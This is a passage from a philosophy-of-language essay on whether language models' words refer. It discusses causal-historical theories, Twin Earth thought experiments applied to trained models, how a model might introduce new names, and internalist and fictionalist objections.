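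| Chemists do so at least when they are talking science | Ordinary speakers would have to defer to just those uses, and even those uses vary |

The last objection draws on the philosopher Michael Weisberg. When a chemist asks a colleague for more warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature, she wants a liquid that is mostly H₂O with a normal mixture of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of its atoms). If she is studying how isotopes affect reaction speed, her colleague will take the same request differently. Ostertag concludes that "water" may not name a single chemical kind even among chemists.

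One could reply that Mandelkern and Linzen were answering a simpler question: why "water" refers to H₂O at all. Ostertag says that their answer doesn't explain even that, because the word also traces back to oxygen. He seems right that listing what was present isn't enough to determine what a word refers to. The same is true of names, since Peano's left hand was also present whenever people greeted him.

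But the history of a word includes more than what was present. A glass of water is a sample of water, whereas it merely contains oxygen. Reinikainen's proposal makes this difference partly causal. The structure of H₂O largely explains why the stuff in lakes is wet and drinkable, while the presence of oxygen does not, since oxygen is also in air, sand and rust. This adds facts about the liquid to the history without adding beliefs about it. If the proposal works, the argument from oxygen fails even against an externalist who wants to leave minds out of the account.

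### Choosing a kind and keeping it

Suppose that no such repair works, and that people could attach "water" to H₂O only by thinking of it in a certain way. This would count against a model's referring to H₂O only if every later user of the word also had to think of it that way. But a speaker could inherit the word along with the kind that earlier speakers settled on, just as someone who inherits a field gets the boundaries a surveyor drew without having to survey it again.

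Ostertag's own account of names starts from a teacher whose "Nixon" already refers to Nixon, and it doesn't require the learner to rule out Nixon's left hand. One can explain a chatbot's "water" in the same way. It refers to H₂O rather than oxygen because it comes from people's word "water", which already referred to H₂O. This explanation leaves open how people's word got its reference, and whether training can do what Ostertag thinks only an intention can do, but the example of oxygen adds nothing to the dispute about intentions.

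His argument therefore damages Mandelkern and Linzen's general claim more than their conclusion about machines. They said that a word's history grounds its reference, and that claim ought to cover the start of the history as well as the later links. Koch claims only that models inherit whatever reference the words in their training text have.

If each borrower had to choose the kind again, many people would fail too. A three-year-old who asks for water has never considered whether she means a compound or one of its elements. Nobody in 1750 had either, since chemists did not isolate oxygen until the 1770s. Iikawa and Sasaki's *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms* raises the qua problem for sixteenth-century speakers in general. It argues that Putnam's experts cannot help, because experts at that time couldn't distinguish water from XYZ either.

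Their own solution is that later scientists partly determine what earlier speakers referred to. Like Michaelson's futurism about "Madagascar", this has the drawback of making what people refer to today depend on what others do later. Still, their argument shows that ignorance about kinds is not a special problem for machines. An opponent could say that people in 1750 at least thought of water as a liquid, which rules out oxygen gas. But they also wrote that water is a liquid, so a model trained on their books would produce that sentence too. Whether this counts as thinking of water as a liquid is a question about the model's mind, not about kinds.

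Chemists' varied usage may mean that people never settled on a single kind. Iikawa and Sasaki describe an example from the philosopher Mark Wilson in which islanders who have never seen an aeroplane watch one fly past and call it a "bird". If they had found it crashed in the jungle, they would have called it a "house". Nothing in their earlier use of "bird" settled whether the word applied to planes. If it is similarly unsettled whether "water" applies to unusual mixtures of isotopes, people pass the word on with that question open, and both the child and the chatbot inherit it that way.

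### Stereotypes and experts

Putnam did hold that to have acquired a natural kind term, a speaker must know its *stereotype*, the features that people conventionally associate with the kind. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" he imagines a man who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. There would be little point in talking to him about tigers. Stereotypically, tigers are big striped cats, elms are common deciduous trees, and molybdenum is perhaps just a metal. The stereotype need not be true of every member of the kind, so an albino tiger is still a tiger.

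Putnam suggests a way to find out what belongs to a stereotype. An adult who speaks excellent English but has somehow never learned the word "tiger" asks people what it means. If being striped is part of the stereotype, they should normally tell him that tigers are striped. A chatbot would tell him this too, and would probably add the tiger's size, jungle habitat and Latin name. Mandelkern and Linzen expected models to do well with stereotypes, because a stereotype connects words with other words.

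Two of Putnam's requirements are harder for a model to meet. He says that English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards, which a model trained only on text cannot do by sight. But many current models can tell them apart in photographs, and a person blind from birth surely has the word "tiger" without being able to do so. Putnam also says that a speaker must know, at least implicitly, that the community expects her to have the stereotype. Anyone who shares Koch's assumption that models have no mental states will deny that they know this.

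A model that lacked the stereotype of a tiger would be an incompetent speaker by Putnam's standards, but its word "tiger" could still refer to tigers. Putnam imagines a man who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. He says that the man uses the word badly, but not in a way that gives it a nonstandard extension, since the question is absurd because it is about tigers.

Putnam used the division of linguistic labour to explain how his own "elm" could refer to elms even though he couldn't identify one. Ordinary speakers defer to people who can tell what belongs to the kind, an arrangement he described as "structured cooperation". Putnam could take a leaf to a botanist, for example. A text-only chatbot has an unusual part in this cooperation because it can explain that an elm leaf is usually lopsided at the base, which a botanist would look for, but it has no leaf to examine or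 show anyone.

Chatbots often change what they say when someone corrects them, but they sometimes yield to a confident user as readily as to a botanist. A speaker who would call a beech an "elm" because a stranger insisted is not deferring to experts. Training gives experts some influence, because botanists wrote part of the text. But people who couldn't recognise an elm wrote far more of it, and training doesn't reliably give more weight to sentences by people who could.

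A model does not have to defer to experts itself. Most of the people who wrote about elms without being able to recognise them belonged to a community with experts, so on Putnam's account their "elm" already referred to elms before any model trained on it. If gardeners filled the web with pages that mistakenly called beeches "elms", those pages would be false because their "elm" would still refer to elms, and a model that repeated the mistake would be wrong for the same reason. The gardeners' use might eventually change what the word refers to, but only if botanists gave up or lost the distinction between the two trees.

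### Models on Twin Earth

The difference between what a model contains and what its words refer to is easiest to see on Putnam's two planets. Suppose a company on Earth and a company on Twin Earth each train a model on everything that people on their planet had printed in English by 1750. Nobody on either planet could then tell H₂O from XYZ, and the two collections are identical, letter for letter. The companies also use the same program and the same random numbers, so the two models end up with identical *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

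If models inherit reference from their training text, the Earth model's "water" refers to H₂O and the Twin Earth model's refers to XYZ. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever accept the underlying principle that a symbol's role in a network's calculations does not determine its reference. Engineers could not discover the difference in reference by inspecting the weights. If the Earth company lost its file and replaced it with a copy from Twin Earth, the weights would be the same, but the model's "water" would now come from books about XYZ.

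That is no stranger than what Putnam said about Oscar and his duplicate, who also matched in every internal respect. The example shows that if the two models' words refer to anything, the weights alone don't determine what they refer to. A sceptic can still say that neither model's words refer to anything.

Suppose that someone merges the two collections and trains a third model on the result. Every sentence about H₂O has an exact copy about XYZ. Context can separate the singer Tom Jones from the lyricist because people write different things about them, but it cannot separate the two planets' uses of "water", which occur in exactly the same contexts. No state inside the model could come from one planet's use of the word rather than the other's.

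Hartry Field's idea of *partial reference*, which Iikawa and Sasaki discuss, seems to fit the merged model's "water" better than the view that the word refers to nothing, or that it refers to both liquids indifferently, as "jade" covers two minerals. Field argued that Newton's "mass" referred partly to each of two quantities that Einstein's physics distinguishes. On his account, a sentence with such a word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. So the merged model's sentence "Water quenches thirst" is true, but "Water contains oxygen" would be neither true nor false if XYZ contains no oxygen.

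Iikawa and Sasaki object that if Field's idea applied to sixteenth-century speakers, their "water" would have referred partly to XYZ, which nobody on Earth had come across. This is a good objection to a theory on which a word partly refers to each of the things its users can't tell apart, but not to using Field's idea for the merged model, because the model's word comes from both liquids. If an Earth user asks this model whether the water in her kettle is safe to drink, the model can take the word from her message, as it could with "Tom Jones", and "water" in its answer will refer to H₂O.

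The last case keeps the training text the same and moves the model. Philosophers have discussed a similar case about people, called *slow switching*, since Tyler Burge's "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988). Someone moves a woman from Earth to Twin Earth without her noticing. On the usual view, her "water" still refers to H₂O when she arrives, so she is mistaken when she points to a pond and says it contains water. After years of drinking the local liquid and talking to the neighbours about it, she comes to use the word to refer to XYZ. Burge and others were mainly interested in whether she could still know what she was thinking. Koch and Wiegmann's experiments give the usual view some support, since participants were more likely to judge that "water" had changed its reference when the settlers had used the word every day.

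Suppose the Earth company ships its model to Twin Earth, where people use it as a chatbot. When a user asks about "water", the model can borrow the word from the user and refer to XYZ for the rest of the conversation. When the model brings up water unprompted, in a poem about the sea for instance, its word comes from training and refers to H₂O. If the company never changes the weights and the system saves no notes, this could continue for decades, because each conversation starts from the same state and nothing builds up as it does in the woman's case.

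A more capable system could switch to using "water" to refer to XYZ. If it controlled a robot that filled kettles every day and kept records of what it did, its use of the word would gradually come to depend on XYZ, and on Devitt's theory those dealings might count as new groundings. Further training could also change the reference. If the company kept training the model on Twin Earth's books, the weights might barely move, because the model already predicts that text as well as it can. But Twin Earth's use of the word would increasingly be what kept the weights as they were, so the model's "water" could come to refer to XYZ with almost no change inside the model.

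## Whether a machine can introduce a name

Koch's argument that training passes reference on to a model cannot explain how a newly coined name could refer to anything, because the name has no earlier uses for the model to continue. On Kripke's account, a chain of uses starts with a baptism, in which someone attaches the name to its bearer with a description or by pointing. It is unclear whether a chatbot names anyone when it writes "Let us call her Vera", or whether a robot names a mug when it aims its camera at it and prints a word.

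### Naming by description

Although Koch assumes that models have no mental states, he says that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description. He finds it plausible that if users picked the name up and kept its reference, a new proper name would have entered our language. He doesn't pursue the point because he thinks it matters more whether familiar names refer.

Koch's concession needs more support than he gives it. For borrowed names, he has training take the place of a speaker's intention, but no training has connected a brand-new name with anything. Suppose an archivist has three unsigned letters in the same handwriting and asks a chatbot to suggest a name for the writer. It suggests "Corvin", and she starts using it. The archivist performs the baptism, because she had already singled out the writer and meant to call that person whatever the chatbot suggested. Similarly,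 parents who draw a baby's name from a hat are still the ones who name the baby.

Suppose she only asks for a summary of the archive. The summary mentions three letters with the same odd spellings, calls their writer "Corvin", and adds that Corvin probably knew the mayor. The archivist had never thought of these letters as one person's work. One objection to saying that she baptises the writer when she adopts the name, using the description in the summary, is that she would take herself to be learning a name, not giving one. Another is that the sentence about the mayor would then have been about nobody until she read it.

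A defender of Koch could instead say that the summary itself introduced the name. English has a standard way of introducing names by description, and the model has learned to continue that practice. The words "the writer of these letters" were already in use, so if training passes on reference, they already pick somebody out. Similarly, a weather service might program a computer to give the next name on a list to any storm above a certain wind speed. The storm would have its name as soon as the computer issued it, even if no forecaster knew. But the service would have adopted that rule on purpose, and nobody has adopted one for chatbots. Pepp, who thinks a model's words get their meaning only from the language in use, could accept "Corvin" only if the rules for adding names are already part of that language. This is probably the best defence of Koch's concession, but a defender would still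 have to explain why the model's sentence introduces a name and doesn't merely look like one that does.

### Bibliotechnism and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald use new names to test a view they call *bibliotechnism*. The view starts from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses, which transmit what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald add the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. By their definition, only something with such attitudes can produce text with *basic* meaning. Bibliotechnism therefore implies that any meaning in a model's text is derivative, like the meaning of a photocopy.

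Language models write new sentences, and copying meaningful words is not enough to make a new sentence meaningful. A program that picks words at random might by luck produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think that each word would keep its meaning but that the whole string would have none, because only chance put the words together. If a program instead took that sentence and swapped in another name, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program preserves the structure of the original. Language models similarly produce intelligible text because they were trained on intelligible text, and they would produce gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish. Bibliotechnism can therefore explain how new sentences made of old words have meaning, but it is harder for it to explain how a new name does.

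Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person and call that person by an unrelated, made-up name. The user would try to guess who it was, so GPT-4 had to give only true facts and never reveal the person's identity. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", a figure born in the eighteenth century who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy and played a critical role in the Revolution. Starlight grew increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, which oversaw the Terror, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. According to an earlier version of the paper, the pamphlet supported the rights of the third estate, the commoners.

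Lederman and Mahowald find it plausible that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. They count the task as a success only if nothing in the training data uses that name for him, so its reference to him cannot come from earlier uses. The *novel reference problem* is to explain how such a name comes to refer if the model has no intentions.

A bibliotechnist can reply that if an editor's software replaced "Robespierre" with "Marion Starlight" throughout a biography, the book would still be about Robespierre. GPT-4 may have done something similar, drawing on what people wrote about Robespierre and putting a new name where his would have gone. The new name's reference would then still be derivative, but it would derive from the name "Robespierre".

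This reply assumes that GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before it wrote the clues, but the clues leave some room for doubt. Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades, wrote the best-known pamphlet about the third estate. One could test the assumption by cutting the answer off after the first clue and having the model finish it a hundred times. If nearly every version fitted Robespierre, that would suggest something the model had learned from texts about him was guiding the answer. If the versions fitted several different people, the first "Marion Starlight" probably had no definite bearer, even if the finished description fits one man well.

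Lederman and Mahowald's other example has no old name to replace. They imagine a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and then describes it using those names. Suppose it draws a house and calls the crooked chimney "Old Tom". Nobody had written about that chimney before, because it did not exist. In the earlier version, they say they assume models can do this and do not show it, but present chatbots can easily do it. A bibliotechnist could say that "Old Tom" stands in for the description "the crooked chimney", which consists of old words. That raises the same problem as "Corvin", which is how a system without intentions can make a name stand in for a description.

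Somebody else's intentions might fill the gap. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people and raise an objection in each case.

| Whose intentions might attach the name | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who gave the model feedback during training | Models without such feedback also write apparently meaningful text, and could probably do these tasks well enough |
| The developers | Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred |
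| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre |
| The reader | A reader could also learn about the weather from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before it, but the croak is not a word |

The objection about developers also counts against Wheeler, who traces the meaning of a model's output to its designers' purposes. The objection about prompts is weaker. If GPT-4 was substituting one name for another, its answer to a random prompt would be about Robespierre anyway, but a user's request can still matter in other cases, as it did when the archivist asked for a name. Lederman and Mahowald think the appeal to readers is the bibliotechnist's best option. Defenders of that appeal could answer the objection about the frog by requiring that the output come from people's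 use of language, which would include a chatbot's output but exclude a croak.

One can also deny that new names like "Old Tom" refer, while accepting that most of a model's words do. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and deny that any of a model's output has meaning. Defenders of either view have to explain how a description of the picture can be easy to follow, and even correct, if some or all of its words stand for nothing.

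### The interpretationist solution

*Interpretationism*, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation predicts accurately, applies in many different circumstances, and is easy to use. "The apple wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use but predicts very little, since nothing besides its falling indicates when an apple wants to fall. "She wanted a coffee" predicts that she will probably not want another after several cups. Atomic physics could in principle predict this too, but nobody could do the calculation.

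They think some interpretationists will already accept that models have attitudes. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may then say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle calculate these answers from the model's weights, but it is far easier to predict them by supposing that the model believes what the user said about Lu. Attitudes in this sense do not require consciousness, and on many philosophical views spiders and fish have them.

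If models have intentions of this kind, the novel reference problem disappears, because GPT-4 would have introduced "Marion Starlight" the way a person does, by intending it to refer to Robespierre, or to whomever "Robespierre" refers to. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have attitudes, as interpretationists understand them.

How strongly the example supports attributing an intention to GPT-4 depends on what one already thinks about minds. Interpretationists can point to the model's behaviour, such as whether its answers to further questions about Starlight continue to fit Robespierre. Someone who thinks that intending requires consciousness or a particular inner structure has only the judgment that the name refers, and could more easily give up that judgment than accept that GPT-4 intended something. Explaining the reference by GPT-4's intentions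 also means abandoning bibliotechnism, since bibliotechnists deny that models have attitudes at all.

### Naming by pointing

Koch says that a model cannot introduce a name by pointing, because it has no direct contact with the world. This is true of a model that handles only text, but many systems now have cameras, and some have bodies, so they can attach a word to what is in front of them. The difficulty is telling whether the word is a name or only a label.

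Software that tracks animals on a wildlife camera may draw a box around a fox and label it "fox 17". If the fox leaves and returns an hour later, the software may label it "fox 18". The new label isn't a mistake, because the number marks a stretch of video rather than an animal, and the same fox doesn't have to keep the same number. By contrast, a warden who names the fox Ruby can still talk about Ruby when no fox is in sight, and she makes a mistake if she later calls a different fox "Ruby".

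*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models handle new words for things they see. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that takes in images as well as text. The tests used pictures of 90 objects. Some were familiar, some were hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and some resembled nothing real. Each object got an invented word; a chair, for instance, became a "blomwich". In one test, a model saw an object with its new word among other captioned pictures, then had to caption an altered version of the object. Gemini used the new words more often than the other four models. All five used them least for familiar objects, which already had names.

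In another test, the models saw an object and its new word, then rated from 1 to 7 whether a changed version could be called by the same word. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings of the same kind. Changes of shape affected the ratings of both people and models most, but the models accepted the words for many altered objects that people rejected. This does not show that the models' words failed to refer, since a toddler who calls cats "dog" also uses a word too widely. But Tür and colleagues chose the words themselves, so their experiments tested learning and not baptism. They also asked about resemblance, which matters for a word like "chair" but not for the name of an individual, since another fox may look exactly like Ruby without being Ruby.

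A test for names would have to distinguish one individual from others just like it. Suppose a kitchen robot sees two identical mugs and says it will call the one on the left "Pip". Someone swaps the mugs while the robot is in another room. If "Pip" labels a certain look, the robot will apply it to both mugs. If it labels a place, the robot will apply it to whichever mug is now on the left. But if the robot hears about the swap and then calls the mug on the right "Pip", it is using the name for one particular mug.

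Someone who thinks that baptism requires an intention can still say that the robot is only keeping good records. An interpretationist would disagree, as with descriptions. But a bibliotechnist would find it harder here to trace the word's reference to people's language, because the robot's own camera connects the word to the mug. If the robot named a mug that no person had ever seen, neither another name nor anyone's description could have supplied the reference.

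### A credit score and a category nobody defined

Some systems produce familiar words that may stand for something new. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever imagine that a woman called Lucie applies for a mortgage. A program called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550 based on her finances and social media activity, and the bank turns her down. Cappelen and Dever treat the score as the statement that Lucie is high risk, and ask what makes it about being high risk rather than some other property.

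SmartCredit has never pointed at or described anything, and it never intended to use "high risk" as others do. Cappelen and Dever propose that training replaces the baptism. Programmers mark old cases by hand as "high risk" or "low risk", then adjust the program until its outputs agree with the marks. On their proposal, training on cases marked for being high risk ties the output "high risk" to that property.

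However, the marks may not pick out a single property. Suppose a programmer called Pat wrongly marks as high risk three people who repaid their loans. The marked people then have in common that each is either high risk or one of those three. One could say that the output stands for the property Pat meant to mark, but then what it stands for depends on a human intention again.

The mathematics of training raises a similar problem. Suppose the program gives a borrower a probability L of being high risk, and A is 1 if the programmers marked that borrower as high risk and 0 if they did not. Two common ways of penalising errors are

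Brier score: (L − A)²

Log loss: −[A log L + (1 − A) log(1 − L)]

If the program gives a high-risk borrower a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2%, while the log-loss penalty rises by half. Training with log loss therefore discourages confident errors more strongly. Cappelen and Dever imagine that the program is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. What the output stands for might then depend on which penalty one uses to work out what training tied it to. It could stand for being high risk, or for a mixed category that nobody defined, containing all bitcoin speculators and everyone else who is high risk. Cappelen and Dever would choose the interpretation that gives the program's users the most knowledge, so what the output stands for can depend on whether the bank lends to speculators.

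It is hard to accept that the words "high risk" on the screen refer to the mixed category. The phrase has an established meaning in English, and a speculator who always repays her loans could fairly complain that it was false of her. The mixed category may describe only how the program sorts people.

If a program does find a new category, people can name it. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. A system searches through medical records, weather data and other data, and picks out a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. No existing word describes it. Researchers could coin one and stipulate that it applies to whatever the system is sorting by. The researchers would then perform the baptism rather than the system,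 much as Le Verrier used a description to name Neptune.

The system might keep changing, though. *Making AI Intelligible* describes a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training. It might become better at finding cancer, settle on a more useful medical category, or drift towards a meaningless mixture of blood readings, while its screen still showed the word "cancer". Cappelen and Dever suspect that in many such cases it is not yet settled what the word refers to, and that the answer will depend on how people come to treat these systems. A coined word could also turn out to name nothing. Le Verrier attributed irregularities in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, but no such planet existed.

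### Invented authors

Chatbots also write names for people who do not exist. Suppose a user asks for sources on lighthouse keeping, and the chatbot cites a 2019 paper by "E. Hallworth" that nobody wrote. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that Frege held that a name such as "Odysseus" can have a sense without a bearer. On his view, a reader can understand "Hallworth", perhaps as the author of that paper, although nobody fits the description. A causal-historical theory has to explain the missing bearer by the name's origin.

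Keith Donnellan gave an explanation of this kind in "Speaking of Nothing" (1974). He traced a name back through its earlier uses to see where its history ended. If the history ended in a way that ruled out any bearer, he called the ending a *block*. For example, a child's use of "Santa Claus" leads back to a story told by parents. On his account, "Santa Claus does not exist" is true because the name's history ends in a block.

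"Hallworth" seems to end in a block too, although nobody told a story, lied or mistook one thing for another. The citation required a surname, and the model produced a likely one. It learned the surname from texts about real Hallworths, but used it as what Kaplan calls a generic name, which belongs to nobody in particular. But if the model has learned about a real historian of lighthouses and credits her with a paper she never wrote, the name refers to her and the citation is a false statement about her.

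An invented name can also match a real person by chance. Suppose a botanist called E. Hallworth lives in Leeds and none of the training text mentions her. The citation is not about her, for the same reason that the ants' trail is not about Peano. Even if a few training texts do mention her, and may have made the surname slightly more likely, the citation is still not about her, just as Kaplan's first name doesn't refer to the David Hume his parents admired. But if her colleagues see the citation and tell one another that Hallworth has written about lighthouses, they are saying something false about her, even though the chatbot's citation referred to nobody.

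English courts dealt with a similar coincidence in a libel case over a 1908 sketch in the *Sunday Chronicle*. The sketch described a churchwarden called Artemus Jones enjoying himself in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had made him up. A barrister of the same name sued, and in 1909 the House of Lords upheld his award because reasonable readers could have thought the sketch was about him. The test concerned what readers would think, so the judgment is compatible with the view that the name referred to nobody. Jones had once written for the newspaper, and the author may have half remembered his name. Even that would not mean the sketch referred to him, since a writer can give a remembered name to an invented character, just as someone can give Napoleon's name to an aardvark.

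## Whether reference needs concepts in the speaker

Kripke and Putnam showed that a speaker can refer to something she knows almost nothing about, not that she could do so with no mind at all. Luke may be ignorant about Peano, but he knows what a person is, what a proof is and what names are for. Even Izzy, who has only ever dealt with a screen, thinks and wants things. One can accept the usual verdict on such cases and still hold that borrowing a word takes a stock of concepts that a machine lacks. In steps, the objection is:

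1. A speaker can borrow a name only if she already has some concepts, at least enough to take the name as a name of something.
2. The externalists' examples do not count against this, because every speaker in them has such concepts.
3. A language model has no concepts.
4. So a language model cannot borrow a name.
5. So the names in its output do not refer.

The requirement in step 1 is plausible. A man who asks a shop for a "Peano", thinking it is a musical instrument, has not asked for the mathematician. But the speaker need not have the right concept. Many students who read that Nicolas Bourbaki wrote a series of mathematics textbooks assume that Bourbaki is a man. The name is a pseudonym for a group of mathematicians, and the students presumably refer to the group while thinking of a person. If a mistaken concept is good enough, the concept does not connect the name to its bearer by describing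 the bearer correctly. If the concept matters at all, it is because only someone who thinks can take up a word as a name.

### Three claims about a chatbot's names

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 without a further assumption, because step 4 is about what the model can do and step 5 is about what its words stand for. It helps to separate three claims:

- *Word reference*: the names in the output refer to things.
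- *Model reference*: the model refers to things by using those names, as a speaker does.
- *Internal aboutness*: some of the model's internal states are about things.

A model can refer to something only if it has an internal state about that thing, since a speaker who refers to Peano must have some state directed at him. All the other combinations of reference and internal aboutness are consistent, and familiar cases illustrate them.

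| Do the words refer? | Does their producer refer? | Does the producer have states about things? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Luke's text message |
| Yes | No | Yes | Green reciting a Swahili sentence he does not understand |
| Yes | No | No | A printed road sign |
| No | Yes | Yes | Someone who says "the whatsit" and means the corkscrew |
| No | No | Yes | A rat that has learned its way round a maze |
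| No | No | No | The ants' trail |

Koch argues only that a chatbot's words refer, so his conclusion could be true even if the chatbot, like a road sign, had no mind. To reach step 5, a critic has to show that words refer only if the person or thing that produces them also refers.

### Baggio and Murphy's rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, answer Mandelkern and Linzen by appealing to *semantic internalism*. On this view, a word is something like an instruction to the brain systems for thinking, planning and reasoning, and its meaning depends on what those systems do with it. Baggio and Murphy follow Strawson in holding that people, not words, refer. They argue that the ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader's brain the same data, and that the difference lies in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something. They conclude that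 neither language models nor their words can refer, because the models lack intentions and the mental structures that connect human language with the world.

Much of Baggio and Murphy's case concerns words other than names. The histories of use behind "democracy" and "love" do not lead back to an object in the world, and "here" in a chatbot's output has no obvious place to refer to. They also imagine John and James hunting each other. It could be true that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. If both sentences simply described one event, that event would have to be skilful and unskilful at once. They conclude that the contrast comes from how people think about the event.

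Such examples limit how far a causal-historical theory can extend, but they don't affect "Peano". Another of their objections, that models work with tokens rather than words, does affect it. GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" hardly has a history as a word. But the printed name "Peano" still referred to Peano when typesetters assembled it from five pieces of metal, none of which had ever referred to anyone.

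Baggio and Murphy agree with externalists that Luke's message is false, but they say it is false according to our internal models of the world. The externalist's main reply is that if everyone alive came to believe that Peano had proved incompleteness, the message would agree with everybody's internal model and still be false. Baggio and Murphy add that the message is false on the assumption that "Peano" refers to Peano in the relevant language or idiolect. But a theory of reference has to explain that assumption, and Luke's beliefs cannot explain it, since they fit Gödel better. Strawson's slogan doesn't help, because the history that externalists have in mind consists of people using "Peano" to refer to Peano.

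Baggio and Murphy also borrow *meta-internalism* from Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja. On this view, even if a name's history determines whom it refers to, it may do so because of the speaker's mental states. If a speaker resolves to use "Gödel" for whoever proved incompleteness, the name's history no longer determines whom she refers to, and only something with a mind can resolve to do that or refrain from it. An externalist can reply that the writers of the training text had minds, and that their use of "Peano" already made it a name whose reference depends on its history. Meta-internalists would reject this reply because they look to the speaker's mental states at the time she speaks. But they reached that condition by thinking about human speakers, who always have mental states when they speak.

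One of Baggio and Murphy's own examples favours the externalist. They think a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to form English sentences would obviously have no philosophical significance, even if it wrote as well as a model trained on Wikipedia. Externalists can agree and explain why, since nobody used the trails to refer to anything. If words never refer, the two models do not differ in this way.

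Baggio and Murphy want to say that chatbots get things wrong. If "Peano taught in Bologna" had no content of its own, they write, it would be false only through its readers' interpretations, and its truth or falsity would depend too much on readers. They suggest that a chatbot's text can be *about* Peano without referring to him, because it is about whatever it would be about if a human being had written it. But a human being could use "Peano" as the name of her cat. The comparison has to be with someone who used the name as the writers of the training text did, which brings back the history that Baggio and Murphy wanted to do without.

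### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*, which covers much more than intending to do something. A thought about Madrid has *original* intentionality because it doesn't get its subject from anything else. A road sign that reads "Madrid 40 km" has *derived* intentionality because it is about Madrid only thanks to the people who use the name and put up signs. Daniel Dennett doubts that this difference is deep, since brains evolved to keep track of things much as instruments are built to. Even so, nobody thinks a road sign needs a concept of a city for the word on it to refer to one.

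A book is usually about something because its author had each of its sentences in mind. A printed sign can have a less direct connection to anyone's thoughts. A machine may stamp it, and the worker who puts it up may be unable to read it. On some motorways, software calculates driving times from the traffic and displays messages such as "Madrid 25 min". Even if nobody has ever had that thought, the sign is wrong if the drive takes an hour. "Madrid" gets its reference from people's use of the name, and the rest of the message gets its meaning from a rule that engineers wrote.

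A chatbot's sentences have neither an author nor such a rule behind them, but if bibliotechnists are right, they still get their meaning from the training text. In that case, the chatbot's words can refer whether or not the model has concepts.

Derived aboutness can come from an existing use of a name rather than from readers. A sign with "Madrid" on it is about Madrid while it is still in the factory, because people had already given the city that name. If the factory printed the wrong distance for the sign's intended location, the sign is wrong before any driver sees it.

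### Meaning that readers supply

Some philosophers think that a chatbot's text gets any meaning it has from the people who read it. Ostertag (2023), in *Meaning by Courtesy*, discusses AUTOGEN, a model that researchers trained further on academics' writings to produce papers in their style. He grants that its sample texts seem coherent and may seem to contain new ideas, but holds that the coherence and novelty exist only in the reader's perception. Readers normally assume that an author wrote in good faith, so they trust the text and expect it to be consistent. They extend the same courtesy to machine-made text, where Ostertag thinks the assumption is misplaced.

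According to Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, widely accepted theories of meaning imply that chatbot output is meaningless, yet people get information from chatbots and may sometimes have better reason to trust them than to trust other people. Mallory resolves this conflict by treating conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. The philosopher Kendall Walton observed that a speaker can tell a listener where Crotone is by saying that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot, though both are only pretending that Italy is a boot. Similarly, people can learn from a chatbot by pretending that it has told them something, although its words are literally meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's "ersatz meaning" is a closely related idea.

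Output that nobody reads is a good test for these views. Suppose a chatbot writes a file of short biographies, one of which contains the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna", although he taught in Turin, and someone deletes the file unread. Most people would say that the file contained a mistake. But if text has meaning only because actual readers grant it, the file contained no mistake. Ostertag himself warns that readers who trust such texts will let falsehoods go unnoticed, which is easiest to understand if the texts contain falsehoods whether or not anyone notices them.

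A defender of courtesy can say that a sentence is false if a competent reader would take it as a false claim. A fictionalist can give a similar answer using Walton's theory. In a children's game in which every tree stump counts as a bear, a stump hidden in a thicket is a bear in the game, even if no child has found it. Likewise, the unread sentence could be a false claim within the game of treating chatbots as speakers.

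Both answers give the right verdict on the deleted file, but they reintroduce the name's history. The competent reader takes "Peano" to stand for Peano, rather than Gödel or anything else, because English speakers have used the name that way. Whether the sentence is really false or only false in the game remains in dispute.

Fictionalism is harder to defend when machines act on one another's output. Suppose a chatbot writes that a customer lives in Bologna when she lives in Turin, and a second program takes the city from that sentence and sends her parcel to Bologna. Nobody pretended anything, and the natural explanation for the mistake is that the sentence was false. A fictionalist can answer that the second program only reacted to a string of letters. That may be true, but those letters sent the parcel to Bologna because people had already given the city that name, and they were not pretending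 when they did.

### The vector grounding problem

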